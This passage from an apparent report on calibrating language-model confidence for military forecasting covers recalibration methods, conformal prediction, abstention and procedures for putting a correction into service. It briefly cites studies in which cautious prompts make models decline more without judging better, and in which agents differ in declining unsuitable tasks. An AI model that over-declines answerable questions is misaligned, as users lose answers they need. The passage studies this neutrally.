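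Shen tested eleven small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using 200 questions from each set to fit the corrections. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) made a similar comparison. The table gives some of their expected calibration errors (ECE) on questions not used for fitting.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Logistic | Isotonic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
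| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | *Wired for Overconfidence* |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | *Wired for Overconfidence* |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | Shen |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 | Shen |

Temperature scaling did badly on Gemma3-1B because the model was right only 25.5% of the time but its stated confidence was almost always high. Eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and task ran into this limit. It is less clear whether isotonic regression or logistic scaling is the better alternative. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most on mathematics questions, while *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found logistic scaling consistently better. With only a few hundred resolved questions,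 logistic scaling is the safer starting point because it has only two parameters to estimate.

A model can have a low ECE after correction and still be useless. Logistic scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model Shen tested, from 0.497 to 0.022 on school science questions. But the model was right a third of the time, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.522, where 0.5 is chance). After the correction, it behaved much like a model that assigns 34% confidence to every answer.

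Larger models can be better at telling likely outcomes from unlikely ones, an ability that recalibration can preserve. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrated seven systems with logistic scaling. The Brier scores of the four without special training fell by 0.077 to 0.102, and their ability to rank outcomes hardly changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.200 after recalibration. If it was one of those four, as it seems to have been, its original score was at least 0.277, which is worse than always answering 50%.

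*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) is the study closest to military work. It tested how well small open models sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles, riots and attacks on civilians. Isotonic regression reduced the models' Brier scores by an average of 17% in Nigeria and 28% in Cameroon, while temperature scaling left them almost unchanged. But isotonic regression also changed every confidence below 80% to about 15% for Llama 3.2 3B in Cameroon, and every confidence below 75% to zero for Mistral 7B in Nigeria. A few hundred past cases cannot show that an answer is never right, so an evaluator who uses isotonic regression should set a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. The models classified past events, which is easier to score than a forecast.

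### Corrections in the wrong direction

Recalibration can require raising a model's confidence instead of reducing it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, found that logistic scaling improved accuracy by moving forecasts toward 0% and 100%. The same kind of correction can harm another system, however. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) multiplied the log odds by $\sqrt{3}$, a value borrowed from earlier work that turns 75% into 87%, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

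Shen's results suggest that the temperature has to be fitted separately for each model on each task. On the 14 combinations that temperature scaling could handle, using a single temperature for all of them left an average ECE of 0.157. Fitting one for each task reduced it only to 0.155, while fitting one for each model on each task reduced it to 0.072.

Human analysts are sometimes underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found this in the intelligence unit they studied and corrected it by multiplying the log odds of the unit's forecasts by 2.2. This reduced the typical gap between forecasts and outcomes from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose 2.2 using the same 1,514 forecasts on which they measured the improvement, which could overstate it, but probably not by much because they fitted only one number.

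The unit's scale had only nine steps, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded the corrected forecasts to the nearest step. The typical gap was still only 4.6 points, but rounding turned every 1/10 into 0 and every 9/10 into 1. The unit's 1/10 forecast of an offensive war would have become 0, ruling such a war out. A correction that improves forecasts on average can therefore remove a warning, so evaluators should separately check how it changes forecasts of rare, serious events.

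When a forecast's probability is corrected, its wording should change to match. On the American scale, a forecast lowered from 90% to 75% moves from "very likely" to "likely". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* automates this rewording by using the corrected confidence to look up suitable hedging expressions, which then guide the rewrite of the answer.

### Conformal prediction

Recalibration improves the probability but, unlike split conformal prediction, offers no guarantee. Split conformal prediction also works with any model. Suppose a model has estimated how long 100 past convoys would take, and the staff wants ranges that contain the actual travel time in 90% of cases.

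1. Set aside past cases that played no part in training or adjusting the model.
2. Give each an error score. Here it is the number of hours between the estimate and the actual time.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 101\times 0.9\rceil = 91$$

where $n$ is the number of past cases, $\alpha$ is the error rate the staff will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

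4. Add and subtract that score from each new estimate. If the 91st smallest error is 3 hours and the model estimates 8 hours for the next convoy, the range is 5 to 11 hours.

The method works because a new case that resembles the old ones is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that its error is no larger than the 91st smallest of the old errors is therefore at least 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model will produce wide ranges.

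When the model chooses between options, the error score can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the model gives 70% to an attack from the north, 20% to the center and 10% to the south. The list includes every option with a probability of at least 15%, so the staff should prepare for the north and the center. The method is less useful for yes-or-no questions, because the list will often contain both answers.

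Higher targets need more past cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99. Even with 100 cases, the threshold is the largest error on record, so one unusual convoy would set the width of every range.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all kinds of cases. If four in five convoys are routine and their ranges contain the truth 98% of the time, the ranges for the rest could contain it only 58% of the time:

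$$0.8\times 98\%+0.2\times 58\%=90\%$$

The commander would care most about the 58%. Computing a separate threshold for convoys on dangerous roads fixes this, provided the past cases include enough of them. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With 100 cases in each set, the rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The larger limitation is that new cases must resemble old ones, a requirement statisticians call exchangeability. Shuffling the old and new cases together should not change their statistical pattern. A new theater breaks this requirement, and so does an enemy who learns when convoys usually arrive and attacks accordingly. If errors follow a normal distribution and are twice as large on the new theater's mountain roads as on the old roads, a 90% range calibrated on the old roads will contain the truth only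 59% of the time.

Even changes to how the software runs can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept eight small models and their questions the same but changed the temperature and the quantization (compression that reduces the memory a model needs). On one set of exam questions with a 90% target, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used to compute the threshold. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. Other mismatches did little harm or produced lists that were too long. A unit that compresses a model to fit on a laptop therefore has to recompute the threshold on that laptop.

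When the staff cannot know which settings will apply, Doula and Mühlhäuser offer a conservative solution in which the evaluator computes a threshold for each likely configuration and uses the largest. The guarantee then holds for all of these configurations, but the lists are longer. The guarantee does not cover an untested configuration, such as one that a vendor introduces without notice.

#### Versions for API users and changing conditions

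Many conformal methods for language models use token probabilities, which many services withhold. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need them and reports that it mostly outperformed methods that do. Conformal prediction can use any error score that the evaluator can compute in the same way for old and new cases, such as one based on the model's stated probabilities or the share of 20 repeated answers that disagree with a given option. A weak score makes the lists longer but leaves the guarantee intact.

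Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted conformal prediction to new subject areas in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They converted each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, trained a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, and gave more weight to old cases that resembled the new ones. This requires prompts from the new area but no outcomes, which would suit the first week of a campaign. They report more reliable coverage on exam questions than standard conformal prediction.

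Weighting has a cost. Suppose 20 of 100 past cases come from mountains and 80 from open country, while 80% of new cases will come from mountains. Each mountain case gets a weight of 4 and each of the others a weight of 0.25, so the 100 cases are worth only about 31:

$$\frac{(20\times 4+80\times 0.25)^2}{20\times 4^2+80\times 0.25^2}\approx 31$$

Weighting also assumes that the same evidence still implies the same chance of an attack. An enemy who starts planting reports violates that assumption, because the chance of an attack given an identical prompt can drop from 67% to 27%.

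When outcomes arrive quickly, the staff can instead adjust the threshold after each one. Suppose it widens the range on each side by 27 minutes after a miss and narrows it by 3 minutes after a success. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the width is stable only when one range in ten misses. If $q_0$ and $q_N$ are the distances in minutes from the estimate to either end of the range at the start and after $N$ convoys, then

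$$\text{share of misses}=10\%+\frac{q_N-q_0}{30N}$$

Online conformal prediction can adjust the range around a model's forecast of each convoy's arrival time. To aim for a 10% miss rate, it might widen the range by 27 minutes on each side after a miss and narrow it by 3 minutes on each side after a hit. If the range is an hour wider on each side after 100 convoys, 12 of them arrived outside their ranges. As long as the width stays within fixed limits, the miss rate must approach 10% in the long run, even against an adapting enemy. But the enemy can choose when the misses occur. If 40 quiet convoys in a row arrive within their ranges, a margin of 3 hours on each side will shrink to 1, just before an attack that delays the next convoy by 9 hours.

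### Abstention

A staff can also let the model answer only when it is confident enough. To choose the cutoff, the evaluator sorts questions with known answers by the model's confidence and calculates its accuracy on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. Plotting accuracy against the share answered gives a curve that slopes downward if the model is more accurate when it is more confident. If the curve is flat, declining to answer reduces the number of answers without improving accuracy.

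Suppose a model is right on 140 of 200 questions, or 70%. If it answers only the 120 it is most confident about and gets 102 right, its accuracy rises to 85%, but the 80 questions it abstains on still need answers. The model would have been right on 38 of those, or 47.5%. If analysts answer them instead and get 60 right, the staff's overall accuracy is 81%. At half an hour per question, this takes 40 hours of analyst time. If no analysts are available, the staff's hardest questions go unanswered.

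The questions a model declines may be the most important ones. Questions about what an enemy is hiding tend to be uncertain, so a model that declines 40% of all questions might decline 15 of the 20 that the commander cares about most. The evaluator should have the staff mark the important questions before the model sees them, then separately report the share of those questions it answered. The intelligence product also has to list the questions the model declined, because a reader could take a missing warning to mean there is no threat.

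Muki and Owolabi report the accuracy of their conflict-coding models on events where confidence was at least 90%. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model and country | Accuracy on all events | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Nigeria | 80.0% | 56% | 94.6% | 61% |
| Mistral 7B, Cameroon | 69.5% | 53% | 81.1% | 56% |
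| Llama 3.2 3B, Nigeria | 86.5% | 84% | 88.8% | 74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Cameroon | 66.5% | 64% | 69.0% | 62% |

Mistral's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in both Nigeria and Cameroon. Llama's confidence hardly did so in Cameroon, where its answers with at least 90% confidence were right 69% of the time, even after temperature scaling. The exact figures are uncertain. The accuracies on all events differ from the paper's main results, where Llama scores 78.5% in Nigeria, probably because they come from a smaller sample.

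Abstention helps a model more when its confidence is a better indicator of whether its answers are correct. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared models that answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy (rank correlation 0.80), but their final accuracy depended mainly on their accuracy across all the questions.

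A cutoff may have worked on past questions by luck. In the example above, the model made 18 errors in 120 answers, or 15%. Even if the evaluator had fixed the cutoff in advance, the data would establish with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 21%. Shen turns this calculation into a rule under which the model may answer by itself only if this upper limit is within the user's error budget. The rule also accounts for the evaluator having tried many cutoffs. With 200 questions for each test, 3 of the 22 combinations met the rule at an error budget of 20%, and none did at 10%.

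Like conformal prediction, the rule fails when the questions differ from those used to set the cutoffs. Shen applied cutoffs set on the school science questions to TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the 20% error limit. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got half of those answers wrong.

### Cautious analysts and cautious prompts

An alternative is to train forecasters to judge more accurately how confident they should be. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated tests with feedback. It also teaches a "premortem", in which trainees assume that their answer is wrong and explain why. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false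 questions about city populations and stated their confidence in each answer. For 20 other questions, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the correct answer.

Averaged over both tasks, the analysts were overconfident by 21 percentage points before the course and by 1 point after it. They became less overconfident on the ranges, but the published averages imply that they still ended up overconfident there by roughly 14 points or more. This was offset in the overall average by the true-or-false questions, on which they began underconfident and became more so. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

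Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident without making them better at judging when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it asked about city populations rather than intelligence questions. Still, the same course could make forecasts less informative at an agency whose analysts are already underconfident, like those in Mandel and Barnes's study.

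Instructions to be careful seem to affect models in much the same way. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked 20 open models about images and offered "none of the above" as an option. A second prompt told them to be highly cautious and to choose that option unless the image clearly supported another. The researchers measured discrimination with a statistic from signal detection theory,

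$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is how often the models chose "none of the above" when it was correct, $F$ is how often they chose it when it was wrong, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination.

With the cautious prompt, average $H$ rose from 26% to 37%, but $F$ rose from 5% to 11%, and average discrimination ($d'$) fell from 1.15 to 1.02. When the models chose "none of the above", they were right about 46% of the time without the cautious prompt and 36% with it. One model, Ovis-2, improved its discrimination from 0.70 to 1.21. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests.

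A shift toward caution can be useful when one mistake would do more harm than another. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) found that GPT-5 and two other models, when told that one of two answers carried a high risk, adjusted their choices accordingly. But a planner who wants a probability needs one that doesn't factor in the harm a mistake would do. Otherwise that harm will affect the decision twice, first through the probability and again when the commander weighs it.

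None of these experiments used military forecasts. An evaluator can test a cautious prompt by asking the model the same resolved questions with and without it. If average confidence falls while AUROC stays the same, a recalibration formula is the better choice, because it can also lower confidence and gives more control over the size of the change.

### Putting a correction into service

A staff could introduce a correction in the following order.

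1. **Fit.** Collect at least 300 resolved questions with the exact model, prompt and settings that users will have. Fit the correction to the oldest 200. Changing how the model reports its confidence, for instance by presenting its answer as the user's, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found to reduce overconfidence, means starting again.
2. **Test.** Apply the correction to the newest 100 and compare Brier scores with and without it. Keep all the questions about one crisis on the same side of the split. Murphy warns that results can be too optimistic when other forecasts of the same question remain in the data used for fitting. If the correction does not help on the newer questions, leave it out.
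3. **Monitor.** Record the original forecast, the corrected one and the outcome. For 90% ranges, check each new batch of 20. Five or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time if the ranges still worked. If coverage had dropped to 64%, as it did when Doula and Mühlhäuser changed the settings, a batch would trigger the alarm about 90% of the time.
4. **Refit.** Do this after an alarm, a model update, a change of settings or a move to a new theater.
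5. **Withdraw.** Stop using the correction if the original forecasts start to score better than the corrected ones, or if the conditions have changed and there are too few outcomes to fit a new one.

A cutoff for abstention can stop working as intended after a model update, even when the new version is better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents decline tasks that they should not carry out. GPT-5.5 distinguished such tasks better than GPT-5.4, with a $d'$ of 1.78 compared with 1.37, but it was also more biased toward acting. The newer of two DeepSeek generations was also more biased toward acting, though it distinguished the tasks about as well as the older one. A staff that kept its old rules for when to trust the agent would have seen it decline tasks less often after the update.

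A new theater has few outcomes at first, so a correction fitted to those alone would be unreliable. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) handles a similar problem by fitting one correction to all past cases and another to each type of case, using only outcomes known at the time. It then blends the two, giving the type-specific correction a weight of $n/(n+50)$, where $n$ is the number of outcomes of that type. Suppose the general correction multiplies log odds by 0.5, and a correction fitted only to the new theater's outcomes multiplies them by 0.8. The staff would use a multiplier of 0.55 after 10 outcomes and 0.65 after 50.

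The staff should decide in advance what will replace a correction it withdraws. If a new model version's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, an old correction that lowers them to 75% will add $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, to their expected Brier score. If they come true only 75% of the time, leaving them uncorrected will add the same amount. Until the staff has enough outcomes to tell which case applies, the product should show the original figure with a note that nobody has tested it under current conditions, and an analyst should make the forecasts on which lives depend.
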